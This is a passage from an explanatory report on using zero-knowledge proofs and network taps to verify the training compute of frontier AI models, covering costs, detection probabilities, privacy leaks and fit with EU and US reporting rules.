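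The design needs eight specialized circuits, called precompiles, for operations like these. An error in one could let a false result pass. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security tools for zero-knowledge proofs, reports that no zero-knowledge virtual machine has been fully formally verified and that most precompiles remain unverified. Chips from different makers also add and round differently, so each type of chip would currently need its own hand-made circuit.

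Some results never reach the chip's main memory. The standard attention routine processes its comparison scores in small pieces and discards them, so the trainer can't commit to them. The checker instead recalculates a smaller sample of attention's final outputs from the committed queries, keys and values.

The trainer proves each layer separately and checks that the output root of one layer equals the input root of the next. It then combines the proofs by proving that it has verified them, which reduces them to about 200 kilobytes. This last stage can require a lot of computation. *Sable* found that proving its original verification procedure would have taken more than a third as much computation as the main proof, and had to simplify the procedure.

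### Why Freivalds' test fails

Freivalds' algorithm, named after Rūsiņš Freivalds, checks a matrix product with much less computation than repeating it. Suppose the trainer claims that A · B = C. The checker picks a random list of numbers, r, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares the answer with C multiplied by r. The two answers are always equal if C is correct and almost always differ if it is wrong. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, repeating the whole product takes a billion multiplications, while this test takes three million.

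The test relies on exact arithmetic. Take the calculator that keeps four digits again. Let A be the single row (1, 1), and let B have the rows (1000, 0) and (0.4, 0.4). The calculator gives C = (1000, 0.4), because 1,000.4 rounds to 1,000. Now let r be (1, 1):

- Multiplying C by r gives 1,000 + 0.4, which rounds to 1,000.
- Multiplying B by r gives (1000, 0.8). Multiplying A by that gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001.

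The answers differ even though C is exactly what the calculator produced, so the test would reject an honest trainer. Sumcheck, the shortcut most large zero-knowledge systems use for matrix products, fails for the same reason. It reduces a claim about a sum of a million terms to twenty short rounds of questions, but only if the order of addition makes no difference.

Accepting small differences would let honest results pass, but it could also let small falsifications pass, and researchers have not yet found a limit that reliably separates the two. Converting every number to an exact whole number would produce numbers too large for the proof system to handle efficiently, and the checker would still have to confirm how the chip rounded each result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope that recent work on approximate sumcheck will lead to a usable test, which could cut the computation needed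 for the main part of the proof by a factor of 10 to 100.

### The running total of FLOP

The checker also adds up the training compute:

total after step t = total after step t − 1 + FLOP in step t

It calculates the FLOP in each step from the private specification and requires the total to stay at or below the declared maximum. Suppose a dense model has 100 billion parameters and trains on 10 million tokens per step. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, each step takes 6 × 100 billion × 10 million, or 6 × 10^18 FLOP. With a declared maximum of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the trainer could prove up to 1.5 million steps, and no valid proof would exist for the next one. A run of a million steps would total 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

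This is the architecture method from the European Commission's guidelines, carried out without showing the auditor the architecture. It could be more accurate than the short formula, because the checker has the model's width and can include attention. Since the checker is public, a regulator could read which operations it counts. The checker could, for instance, leave out recomputed activations, as the Commission's rules require.

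The formula assumes a proof for every step, but the auditor checks only a sample of steps. This is a small problem for dense pre-training. If every step processes the same number of tokens, the total is the FLOP per step times the number of steps in the chain. If the trainer increases the number of tokens per step during the run, as developers often do, the specification has to include the schedule so that the checker can calculate the total up to any step.

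In the scheme Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe, the running total is public, which suits a law that requires the figure itself. A trainer that only had to prove it stayed below a threshold would want to keep the total private and publish only the result of the comparison. A zero-knowledge proof allows this too.

### An example with two layers and two machines

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues illustrate the audit with a two-layer network. Machine 1 holds the first layer's weights, W1, and machine 2 holds the second layer's weights, W2. After each layer, a function called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Their formula for the network omits the second ReLU, but their steps include it. The auditor taps the cable between the machines.

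They use symbols throughout, but small numbers make the steps easier to follow. Suppose the input is (1, 2), W1 has the rows (0.5, 1) and (1, −1), W2 is the single row (2, 1), and the correct answer is 4. One training step goes like this:

1. Machine 1 multiplies W1 by the input and gets (2.5, −1). ReLU turns this into (2.5, 0).
2. Machine 1 sends (2.5, 0) to machine 2, and the tap hashes the message.
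3. Machine 2 multiplies W2 by (2.5, 0) and gets 5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The answer is 1 too high.
4. Machine 2 calculates how each of its weights contributed to the error. It sends the error signal (2, 1) back to machine 1, and the tap hashes that message too.
5. Machine 1 ignores the second part of the signal, because ReLU had set that value to zero.
6. Both machines adjust their weights slightly. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first row of W1 becomes (0.48, 0.96) and W2 becomes (1.975, 1). The network's answer to the same input is now 4.74, closer to 4.

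Along the way, the trainer publishes Merkle roots of each layer's input, output before and after ReLU, error signals and new weights.

Now the auditor asks about the first output of machine 1 in this step. The trainer repeats the step and gives the checker the specification, the input (1, 2), the weights (0.5, 1), the output 2.5, the value after ReLU and the relevant piece of the message. The checker then confirms that:

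1. the specification matches the fingerprint in the original commitment;
2. the input and the weights match their published roots;
3. 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 equals 2.5, and this output matches its root;
4. ReLU of 2.5 is 2.5, and this value matches its root;
5. the same 2.5 appears at the right place in the message that the tap hashed.

Suppose the trainer had really used a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5. Machine 1 would have sent 2.7 to machine 2, and the tap's fingerprint would cover a message containing 2.7. The trainer could still publish false roots for 0.5 and 2.5, but the fifth check would fail.

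The auditor receives the proof, the word "PASS" and the fingerprints the checker used. A laptop can verify the proof in milliseconds. The auditor also compares the fingerprints with the published chain and the tap's record, since a proof about different fingerprints would be worthless.

| Item | Trainer | Checker | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training specification | Has all of it | Receives it as a private input | Has only its fingerprint |
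| Weights | Has all of them | Receives the values it needs for the sample | Never receives them |
| Intermediate results and error signals | Has all of them | Receives the values it needs for the sample | Never receives them |
| Trainer's Merkle roots | Computes and publishes them | Tests the hints against them | Reads them from the chain |
| Tap's Merkle roots | Has no part in making them | Tests the message against them | Reads them from the tap |
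| Proof | Runs the software that produces it | Its run is what the proof certifies | Verifies it |

The checker handles private data, but it runs on the trainer's machines, so the data never has to leave them.

The example is much simpler than a language model. It needs only four of the eight precompiles, because it has no attention or normalisation (which keeps values in a suitable range) and uses a very simple optimiser. The checks also cover only the forward pass on machine 1. The checker would test the error signals in the backward pass in the same way, by recalculating sampled products and comparing them with the published roots.

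### What researchers have tested so far

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have designed a system and measured some of its components. They measured how much repeatable arithmetic slows training and how much the hashing interferes with the chips' other work, and they tested which ways of exchanging data between chips give repeatable results. They estimated the number of constraints per multiplication and the speed of the proofs. They have not reported a complete proof of even one training step.

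The backward pass is the biggest technical risk. Kaizen and VeriLoRA both prove it, but only after converting the model to whole numbers. Nobody has proved it for a complete language model with the rounding that chips use. The researchers' first goal is to prove error signals that match the chip's results bit for bit, in a model with just one million parameters. If that is impossible, they expect to have to redesign the protocol.

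Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029. The estimate depends on several research groups making progress at the same time. Xia and colleagues call the design a blueprint and cite it under a more cautious title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*.

Regulators could start using network taps and committed records before the proofs are ready, because Cankaya's sealed room also relies on both. If the two projects agreed on a record format, a data centre could start with the sealed room and switch to proofs later.

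## Judging what the proof would cost and what it would miss

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their audit would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a dense model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. On a $100 million training budget, that is $2 million to $10 million. Nearly all of the added cost would come from training the model in a way that someone can check later. The proofs would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and checking the compute total alone would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

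### The cost during training

| Item | Cost on a $100 million budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable arithmetic | $1.6–8.2 million | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Hashing intermediate results | $0.5–1.5 million | Estimate for improved software |
| Storing recent weights | About $50,000 a year | Estimate |
| A broad set of challenges | About $326,000 | Estimate |

Meta's logged chip hours come to about 78 days on 16,384 chips, so an overhead of 2% to 10% would have made the run two to eight days longer.

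The slowdown from repeatable arithmetic grows with the length of the training texts. In the tests it was 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192. Meta trained Llama mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, so 8.2% is the best guide. The slowdown might be somewhat smaller for a larger model, because attention causes most of it and takes up a smaller share of the work in a wider model.

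These tests did not split individual layers across several chips, which developers of very large models usually do. The fastest repeatable setting for such splitting reduces the bandwidth between chips by 64%, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think this could lengthen each step by 6% to 10%. They expect custom software to remove most of the delay, but without it the total overhead could approach 20%.

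The hashing estimate also looks optimistic. The current version slows training by 1.6% to 3.3%, and the lower figure in the table assumes a better version. Xia and colleagues built a fine-tuning system with a different design, which commits to the values passing between blocks of layers, then reruns a sample of blocks in trusted hardware. It slows training by 11% to 36%.

The budget leaves out the network taps, which could be expensive. A fast link between servers carries 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second. Nvidia's BlueField-3 network card can hash only about 10 gigabytes per second, so the weaker version of the tap would need faster hardware too.

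### The cost of the proofs

The $326,000 pays for many small checks and a few large ones, at $2 per chip-hour:

| Challenge | Cost of each | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation, such as a matrix product | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| A full training step | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

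Proving one multiplication and addition might take 50 to 150 constraints instead of the assumed 90, and the assumed proving speed may be too high. At 150 constraints and half the assumed speed, the total cost would be about $1.1 million, which is still only about 1% of the budget.

A bigger problem is that the $14,000 estimate assumes a training step of only 2,048 tokens. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume a run has 100,000 steps, so a run of 15.6 trillion tokens would have 156 million tokens in each. To check one entry of a weight update, the checker must add up a contribution from every token in the step. By the paper's formula, a step of 10 million tokens would need about 3.7 × 10^15 constraints for the weight updates alone, and the proof would cost about $2 million. Ten such proofs would cost a fifth of the training budget. The trainer could commit to partial sums and let the auditor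 sample those, but the estimate does not include that cost.

A check of compute alone mostly avoids this problem, because it relies on the opening proof, for which the auditor can choose a small batch. It is also cheaper because a trainer that wants to report too little compute has only a few options, and each leaves a specific trace:

- If the model is wider than declared, its weight tables have the wrong shape, and opening a single committed weight can reveal this.
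- If it has more layers than declared, the error signal at the last declared layer doesn't match the specification.
- If it trains on more data than declared, some of its inputs are missing from the committed data set.
- If it runs more steps than declared, the tap counts too many exchanges between servers.

The $15,000 to $25,000 therefore covers the opening proof, about ten checks of the training inputs and a comparison of two counts. A general audit of 500 to 1,000 randomly chosen full steps would cost $7 million to $14 million, even at the lower price per step.

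### Why an earlier estimate was 500,000 times the cost of the computation

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US think tank RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times the original computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat this as an estimate for training and say their own design needs about five orders of magnitude less computation, but the two figures are not really comparable.

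Baker and colleagues roughly estimated how much slower proofs are than ordinary text generation, using a model that normally produces 668 tokens per second as the baseline. zkLLM, the system that proves single answers, takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. If each pass produces one new token, proving takes 668 × 803, or about 536,000, times as long as generating the text. But during training, one pass processes thousands of tokens at once. When Xia and colleagues ran zkLLM on prompts of 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, proving a layer took 249 to 341 times as long as running it.

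The new design also doesn't reduce the computation needed to prove each operation. At the assumed speed of a million constraints per second, one chip can prove about 11,000 multiplications and additions per second. In Meta's training run, each chip performed about 200 trillion per second. Proving every operation on the same number of chips would therefore take about 18 billion times as long as training did. The audit is feasible only because it proves a tiny sample of the run.

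### How many checks catch undeclared data

Suppose the true amount of training data is α times the declared amount. A randomly chosen input then belongs to the declared data with probability 1/α. The chance that Q independent checks all miss the extra data is (1/α)^Q, so

P(detect) = 1 − α^(−Q)

If a trainer used twice the declared data, one check would catch it half the time and seven checks would catch it 99% of the time.

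| True data as a multiple of the declared amount | Checks needed for a 99% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 1.3 | 18 |
| 1.1 | 49 |
| 1.03 | 156 |
| 1.01 | 463 |

Detecting an excess of 30%, the same size as the EU's margin of error, takes 18 checks. If a dense model's declared compute were 3% below a threshold, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training compute appears to be, the auditor would need 156 checks. Each check takes little work, because the trainer only has to show that an input belongs to the committed data set.

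The formula assumes the undeclared data replaces declared data in some of the published steps. A trainer could instead add undeclared examples to every step and commit only to the declared ones. The input checks would pass, so the auditor would have to check the weight updates, which takes the most computation.

### How one false step could hide a whole run

If 1% of the steps are false, checking 1,000 random steps would miss all the false ones with probability 0.99^1000, or about 4 × 10^(−5). But 1,000 full-step proofs would cost $14 million at the published price. The $326,000 package includes only ten proofs, which would find a false step about 10% of the time.

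The added value of the package's 10,000 single-operation checks depends on how the trainer cheats. Together, they will almost certainly find a false step if the false steps are wrong throughout, but they have only about a 4% chance of finding one if each false step contains just one false matrix product out of about 2,600.

If only one step in a run of 100,000 is false, 1,000 full-step proofs would have a 1% chance of including it. Although that step accounts for only a hundred-thousandth of the run, a trainer could use it to replace the model's weights with weights it had trained elsewhere, then continue honestly. The published record would look like one continuous run but leave out most of the compute.

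Baker and colleagues warn about records that join parts of different runs in this way. Random sampling will probably miss the join, which is the only inconsistency. They instead recommend running tests that take little compute on every part of the run, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the weights. To add such a test to the audit, the trainer would have to prove the size of the weight change at every step without revealing the weights.

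Proving every step in full would close the gap, but at $14,000 per step it would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention proofs that cover every step as a possible upgrade but do not consider them ready to use. They accurately describe the current design as good at detecting widespread cheating, but for a compute threshold, a trainer may need to cheat only once.

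### When an honest run fails the audit

Chips sometimes produce a wrong result without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite about one such fault per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, which would mean 100 to 1,000 faults in a run of 10 million chip-hours. When the trainer repeats an affected step, the fault normally won't recur, so the new result won't match the committed one and the proof will fail.

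If each fault affected a different step, an audit of 1,000 steps out of 100,000 would include between one and ten of them. At the upper end, hardware faults would be as common as the 1% of false steps in the earlier example. Treating every failed proof as fraud would therefore lead auditors to accuse honest companies, but accepting hardware faults as an excuse would let dishonest companies blame hardware for false steps. Statistical tests might distinguish the two, since real faults should follow known patterns of hardware failure, but nobody has developed such tests yet.

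Cankaya raises the same problem for the sealed checking room. He wants the two sides to test the system for typical false alarms before they rely on it, and to agree on how to investigate a mismatch. Investigators would probably need to see more of the trainer's records, so a company with many hardware faults might have to give up some of the privacy the proof was supposed to protect.

### Frontier training the design doesn't cover

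The audit covers only dense pre-training at one site. It does not cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training, which used a mixture-of-experts architecture, or its reinforcement learning. This is a serious limitation because developers now widely use both techniques in frontier models.

A dense model's training specification fixes the sequence of calculations in advance, but in a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router selects the experts for each token during training. The trainer would have to commit to those selections and prove that the router picked the experts with the highest scores, with a fixed rule for ties. The selections also determine how data moves between servers, which makes the tap's record harder to match with the model. The computation needed for the proofs would depend mainly on the experts each token uses, so a model like Kimi K2 would take much less computation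 to audit than a dense model with a trillion parameters.

For reinforcement learning, the trainer would have to commit to the random seeds behind the model's answers so that it could reproduce those answers later. If another model graded the answers, that model's training would need an audit too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and coding tasks, where a simple program can grade the answers.

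The proof also has a gap when a training run spans several data centres, because different companies may control the connections the auditor needs to tap. Even at a single site, when a trainer splits a layer across chips in the same server, there is no independent record of the data those chips exchange.

The design also needs a proof of the backward pass in the chips' own arithmetic. Xia and colleagues cite the design in a later survey but report no such proof for a complete language model. The systems they measured still convert the models' values to whole numbers or a fixed number of decimal places.

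Proofs have advanced faster for models that run on whole numbers. Xia and colleagues cite a system from the company Attestable that proves 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single H100. That is a large improvement on zkLLM, but it covers only finished models, not training. If developers also trained in whole numbers, the audit could use Freivalds' test, which takes much less computation.

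The 36-month forecast for a deployable proof of concept applies only to dense pre-training. It depends on the backward pass, a faster repeatable version of attention, and a reliable way to match network traffic with the model's numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the main alternative, custom chips built for verification, to take six to ten years. Their 36-month schedule seems possible for a limited demonstration but ambitious for a tool regulators could use on current frontier models.

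### Proving "at least" is easier than proving "at most"

A trainer can use its records to prove that a run took place and how much compute it used, but the records can't rule out other training. Similarly, shop receipts can prove that a customer spent at least $50, but not that the customer spent nothing else.

Baker and colleagues make a similar distinction. If a rule requires a developer to do something, such as run a safety test, an inspector only needs to check the work the developer declares. If a rule forbids something, the inspector also needs evidence that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. A claim that a model used less than 10^25 FLOP needs this additional evidence, because the checker can enforce a limit on the steps in the published chain but has no information about training outside it.

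For a single model, the trainer can close much of this gap. It can generate the starting weights from a public seed, which shows there was no earlier training. If the fingerprint of the released weights matches the last entry in the chain, there was no later training. But every step in between must be genuine, because a single false one could hide a large amount of compute.

Some compute contributes to a model without appearing in its chain of training steps. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private synthetic data and 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model on it. The chain would show a total below 10^25 FLOP, but the European Commission's rules would also count the data generation, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25. To prove the correct total, the developer would also have to prove how much compute it used to generate the data.

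It is harder to prove that a developer has trained no model above the threshold, because a hidden model needn't appear in any record. Cankaya, who is concerned with agreements between rival states, doubts that checking training totals would be enough to prevent secret development. He wants evidence of everything the chips do, and safeguards against hidden work.

### Accounting for every chip

Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting to detect hidden runs. An inspector estimates how much computation all of a developer's chips performed, then subtracts everything the developer has declared and shown to be genuine. If almost nothing is left over, the chips did not have enough spare computation for a large undeclared run. Chips are easier to account for than data or algorithms because a large cluster needs buildings and a lot of electricity, while a data set can fit on a few disks.

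The first difficulty is measuring the computation. A chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, and its power use does not translate simply into a number of operations. Baker and colleagues would use power meters and other sensors to look for signs of extra work, such as a declared job running more slowly than it should or chips drawing more power than the job requires.

The developer would also have to account for all its other work, including experiments and customers' requests. It could try to hide a training run by overstating that work, reporting the same job twice or submitting code that includes calculations the chips never performed. Inspectors could find duplicates fairly easily, but Baker and colleagues expect the unperformed calculations to be harder to detect. The developer would have to keep customers' prompts for a time so that inspectors could check a sample.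 This would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running the model, but many customers would object.

Small errors in the accounts could hide large training runs. A million H100s running all year at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed would perform about 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP. If the accounts left 1% of that unexplained, the gap could contain a run of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 25 times the EU's threshold of 10^25. The accounts would have to balance to within 0.04% to rule out a hidden run at the threshold. Such a run would need only 10,000 of the chips for about 15 days. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activity that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Compute accounting might therefore work for an international limit on very large runs, but it looks far too imprecise to enforce the EU's threshold on the largest companies.

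Other checks could make it harder to run hidden work. Cankaya suggests filling a machine's spare memory with random data and then asking for pieces of it at short notice, leaving no room for an undeclared model. Filling the working memory of a group of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours. The tamper-proof chips that Petrie and colleagues propose could sign a statement that no model above a threshold had ever been trained on a given set of devices. But that statement would cover only chips with the new hardware, and millions of chips without it are already in use.

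None of this helps if the inspectors don't know a data centre exists. Baker and colleagues propose tracing random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, so that nobody could divert large numbers unnoticed. They also recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, which could begin without new technology. A secret run would involve engineers, data centre workers and suppliers, any of whom might report it. How well these measures worked would depend on how many people knew about the run and how loyal they were to the company or government behind it.

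## Testing what the proof reveals and which duties it would meet

Even an audit that caught every false figure would be of little use to a developer if it revealed the model's design or if no regulator would accept the result. The public record of the audit that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe would reveal more than the model's layer count and approximate size, the only facts they say outsiders could infer from it. Fairly small changes to the protocol would stop most of the leaks. Neither the EU rules nor the US state laws specifically require developers to disclose the layer count, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that the reporting rules already require them to disclose both facts.

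### What developers already disclose

The EU's *Model Documentation Form* asks for the total number of parameters but not the number of layers, and a provider can describe the architecture in 20 words without giving the layer count. The Commission would probably learn that count only if officials demanded it, or if a provider contested its model's classification and followed the advice to include the architecture. California and New York require neither number.

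The form and the audit also have different audiences. Providers send the form to the AI Office only on request, and Article 78 requires officials to keep it confidential. In the audit, the trainer publishes its commitments on a public ledger, where competitors can read them.

An official who knows the layer count could use it with the parameter count to estimate the model's width. For Llama 3.1 405B, the estimate would be within 1% of the true width, even with the rounded parameter count on the form.

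### Counting layers and choosing entries

The trainer publishes six Merkle roots per layer, so anyone who sees 756 roots for one training step can divide by six and get 126 layers. The security analysis in the same paper describes a safer version, in which the trainer combines all the roots from a step and publishes only the result. But the auditor still needs to know how many layers there are to choose which ones to check.

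The same problem arises with the entries of a table, but here the paper doesn't acknowledge a leak. For 2,048 tokens, the output of one Llama layer is a table with 2,048 rows and 16,384 columns. To pick entries at random, an auditor has to know the number of columns, which is the model's width.

Even an outsider who saw only the chosen positions could work out the width. The recommended sample is 4,605 entries. If their column numbers are drawn at random from 1 to 16,384, the highest will on average be within about four of the maximum, and rounding it up to the next multiple of 128 will almost certainly give the exact width. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say the protocol makes the sampled positions public, but they don't mention that the positions reveal the width.

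The checker could instead select the layers and entries by combining a random number from the auditor with the table sizes in the private specification. The auditor would see only the random number and the result. Because the checker's code is public and the proof shows that it ran correctly, the trainer couldn't steer the choice. This would add perhaps a few hundred constraints per entry, compared with about 1.5 million to check the multiplications behind one entry of a Llama-sized table.

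### Dividing the running total

The running total of FLOP reveals the parameter count of a dense model. Suppose the total rises by 6 × 10^18 FLOP at each step and the model trains on 10 million tokens per step. Dividing 6 × 10^18 by 6 × 10 million gives 100 billion parameters.

An outsider could probably work out the number of tokens per step, because the training schedule is public in the paper's security analysis. To pick examples at random, the auditor also has to know how many the data set contains. If training uses each example once, dividing the number of examples by the number of steps gives the examples per step.

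This reveals little to the AI Office, since the provider already reports compute, data size and parameters. The office can do a similar calculation from the form alone, and for a mixture-of-experts model the result is the number of active parameters, which the form leaves out. DeepSeek-V3's entries would be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, which imply about 37 billion active parameters. The calculation works because pre-training accounts for nearly all of that model's compute.

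Competitors would learn much more, especially because the checker's total is exact. They could try plausible combinations of layer count, width and feed-forward size, and discard any that didn't reproduce the published number.

The trainer can avoid this by committing to the running total instead of publishing it. Each proof would show that the new hidden total equals the old one plus the compute for that step, and that the new total is still below the limit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include "at or below" proofs in their design but keep the counter public, so the proofs don't hide the total. Where the law requires a figure, the trainer could prove a range. A proof that the total lies between 2.25 × 10^25 and 2.35 × 10^25 would support a reported figure of 2.3 × 10^25 without revealing any more digits.

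The declared limits could also reveal the compute per step if they matched the trainer's plans. An example would be a promise to use at most 6 × 10^24 FLOP and at most a million steps. It would be safer to declare the legal threshold as the compute limit and set a generous limit on steps.

Timing could reveal the size even if the total stayed hidden. At the speed Meta reported, its 16,384 chips would need about 0.9 seconds for a step of 6 × 10^18 FLOP. Someone who knew the cluster and saw a new entry in the chain every 0.9 seconds could estimate the compute per step, with an error that depended mostly on the chips' utilisation. The paper doesn't list timing in what its record reveals. The trainer could publish entries in batches at fixed times, since the audit only requires the record to be final before the auditor reveals its random number.

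### Guessing the private specification

The auditor receives a plain hash of the training specification, so anyone can test a guess by hashing it. How well the hash protects the specification therefore depends on how hard the contents are to guess.

A stranger would find the model's design details very hard to guess from the hash, because the specification includes the chip type, the software versions, how the chips are grouped and many other settings, and a single wrong entry changes the hash completely. But a former employee or a supplier might know everything except the layer count and the width, and could try every plausible pair in well under a second.

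The specification includes a random seed, which determines how the software shuffles the data. Guessing a seed chosen at random from 2^256 possibilities would be infeasible, but developers often use a memorable one such as 42, and many programs accept only 32-bit seeds. There are about 4.3 billion of those, so a computer testing a billion guesses per second would need about four seconds to try them all for each candidate architecture.

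The paper's privacy argument depends on the commitments hiding their contents, but the published formula includes no random number to hide them. The standard fix is to add a secret 256-bit random number before hashing, which takes almost no extra computation. The hash of the declared limits also needs one if the trainer wants to keep the limits private at first, because round numbers like 9 × 10^24 are easy to guess.

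The fingerprint of the starting weights would also need protection if the trainer generated those weights from a public seed, as Shavit proposed to rule out hidden earlier training. Anyone could then test a guess at the architecture by generating its starting weights, computing their Merkle root and comparing it with the published one. To prevent this, the trainer could mask the root with a secret random number and prove in zero knowledge that the weights came from the seed.

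### Watching the cables

The size of the messages between servers depends on the shape of the model. If one server sends a layer's output for 2,048 tokens to the next, at two bytes per number, the message is 67,108,864 bytes. Dividing that by 2,048 and then by two gives the model's width, 16,384. Total traffic also grows with the number of layers, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use this to detect a model with more layers than its trainer declared. An auditor who used this check would learn the layer count.

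A more serious risk is that the tap has access to the data itself. In the kind of training the paper tested, each server stores only part of the weights and fetches the rest from other servers at every step, so a compromised tap could copy the whole model. In the stronger version of the design, the auditor owns the tap.

In the paper's security analysis, the tap has a secret key, so an auditor without the key can't test guesses about the traffic against the published fingerprints. But the analysis doesn't cover a compromised tap, or leaks through side channels such as message size. It is also unclear how the trainer would keep the key from an auditor who owns the device.

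Cankaya's design for the sealed checking room offers a better safeguard, because the trainer receives a copy of everything the taps send out and can confirm that it consists only of hashes. The taps could also release a fixed number of hashes per minute to hide the volume of traffic. The auditor could no longer directly compare the number of exchanges with the number of published steps, so the tap would have to commit to its count, and the trainer would have to prove that the hidden count matched the chain.

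With all these repairs, the public record would show how long the run was and whether it passed, but very little about the model's shape. Nobody has yet designed a single protocol that includes all the repairs or analysed their combined security. A simpler option is to give the record only to the regulator instead of putting it on the public ledger. Competitors would not see it, but the developer would again depend on officials to protect part of its design.

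### Matching the proof to each duty

The table assumes that someone builds the audit and repairs the leaks. "Provable" means that the design could support a proof for a dense model, not that such a proof exists.

| Item | Verdict | What a proof could establish | What the developer would still have to state |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice above 10^25 FLOP | Partly provable | That a finished run passed the threshold | The forecast, if the notice is due before training |
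| Training compute | Partly provable | The compute of dense pre-training | All other compute that counts |
| Method of measuring compute | Plain disclosure | Nothing, though the checker's code could accompany the description | The method and its assumptions |
| Total parameters | Provable | The rounded number or its range | Nothing else |
| Size of the data | Partly provable | The number of training tokens | The size of the testing and validation data |
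| Data sources and filtering | Partly provable | How much of the data a public classifier flags | Sources, rights and methods |
| Architecture and design | Plain disclosure | Nothing that replaces a description | A general description |
| Training process | Partly provable | That the recorded run followed a declared procedure | The description and the reasons for the main choices |
| Training time | Partly provable | Calendar days, from dated entries in the chain | Days of chip use |
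| Energy | Plain disclosure | Nothing | Meter readings or an estimate |
| Compute for a sample task | Provable | The number of operations, from the specification | The task and the hardware |
| Evidence of the model's authenticity | Provable | That the released weights came from the recorded run | Where to find the model |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing | Partly provable | A score on a fixed test | The choice of tests and the testers' findings |
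| Safety frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports | Plain disclosure | Nothing | The documents themselves |
| New York registration | Plain disclosure | Nothing | Owners, addresses and contacts |

The authenticity row is a good place to start because the *Model Documentation Form* already suggests a secure hash as evidence when a provider distributes the model's files. A provider could enter the hash of the released weights there and prove that it matches the final weights from the recorded run. Without that link, the proof might describe a real training run that produced a different model.

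A proof about data content would rely on sampling. The auditor would pick random documents from the committed data set, and the trainer would prove how a public classifier labelled them. About 23,000 documents are enough, by a standard statistical bound, to show with 99% confidence that the true share of flagged documents is at most one percentage point above the share in the sample. However, running a large classifier inside the proof could take a lot of computation, and any errors the classifier made would carry over into the result.

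The proof doesn't cover energy use, because the checker verifies only the calculation. Two runs with the same operations can use quite different amounts of energy on different chips. A provider can enter "N/A" on the form if it can't estimate its energy use because its cloud company hasn't supplied the necessary information.

To verify a benchmark score, the trainer would prove that the committed weights achieve it under a public test program. *zkLLMPoT* does something similar for prediction scores. Safety frameworks and risk assessments depend on judgement, and a cryptographic proof can't show that a company considered the right dangers.

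A proof would have even fewer uses under the state laws. Compute only determines whom they cover, so the useful thing to prove is that a model stayed below 10^26 operations. Similarly, in the EU, a proof that a model used less than 10^25 FLOP mainly helps a provider that has nothing to notify, which would keep the proof in case officials asked why it hadn't sent a notice.

### The legal total is larger than the proved total

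The checker counts the operations in one training run, but the European Commission wants all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. For example, a developer might train a dense model with 200 billion parameters partly on private data generated by an earlier model of the same size.

| Stage | Calculation | FLOP | Covered by the proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 6.5 trillion tokens | 6 × 200 billion × 6.5 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 | Yes |
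| Writing 4 trillion tokens of private synthetic data | 2 × 200 billion × 4 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Fine-tuning on 50 billion tokens | 6 × 200 billion × 50 billion | 6 × 10^22 | No |
| Generating 2 trillion tokens in reinforcement learning | 2 × 200 billion × 2 trillion | 8 × 10^23 | No |
| Training on 500 billion of those tokens | 6 × 200 billion × 500 billion | 6 × 10^23 | No |
| Total | | 1.1 × 10^25 | |

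The developer could truthfully prove that pre-training used less than 9 × 10^24 FLOP and still have to notify the Commission. If the developer presented the proof as covering the whole model, the Commission could fine it for giving misleading information. The statement accompanying a proof therefore has to name the run and the stages the proof covers.

The proof would also go out of date, because each further round of training after release adds to the legal total.

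A developer could report a proved subtotal and an ordinary estimate for the rest. In the example, the regulator would have to take about 28% of the total on trust instead of all of it. If the unproved stages actually used twice the compute the developer estimated, the true total would be about 28% above the reported estimate, just within the Commission's 30% margin. The proof would help less for models that rely more on reinforcement learning or synthetic data.

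Some of the missing stages look easier to add than others. Fine-tuning on a fixed data set works much like pre-training, so the trainer could record it as a second run that starts from the final weights of the first. For synthetic data, the trainer could commit to all the text the model generated, including what was discarded, and prove a random sample of it.

### Would a proof satisfy the notice?

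Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider's notice to contain the "information necessary to demonstrate" that its model has met the threshold. In its guidelines, the European Commission asks for the compute estimate and the method used to produce it. The Article's wording alone might allow a proof that the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP, without the exact figure, but a company that sent only a proof would risk a dispute over a number it must also enter in its documentation.

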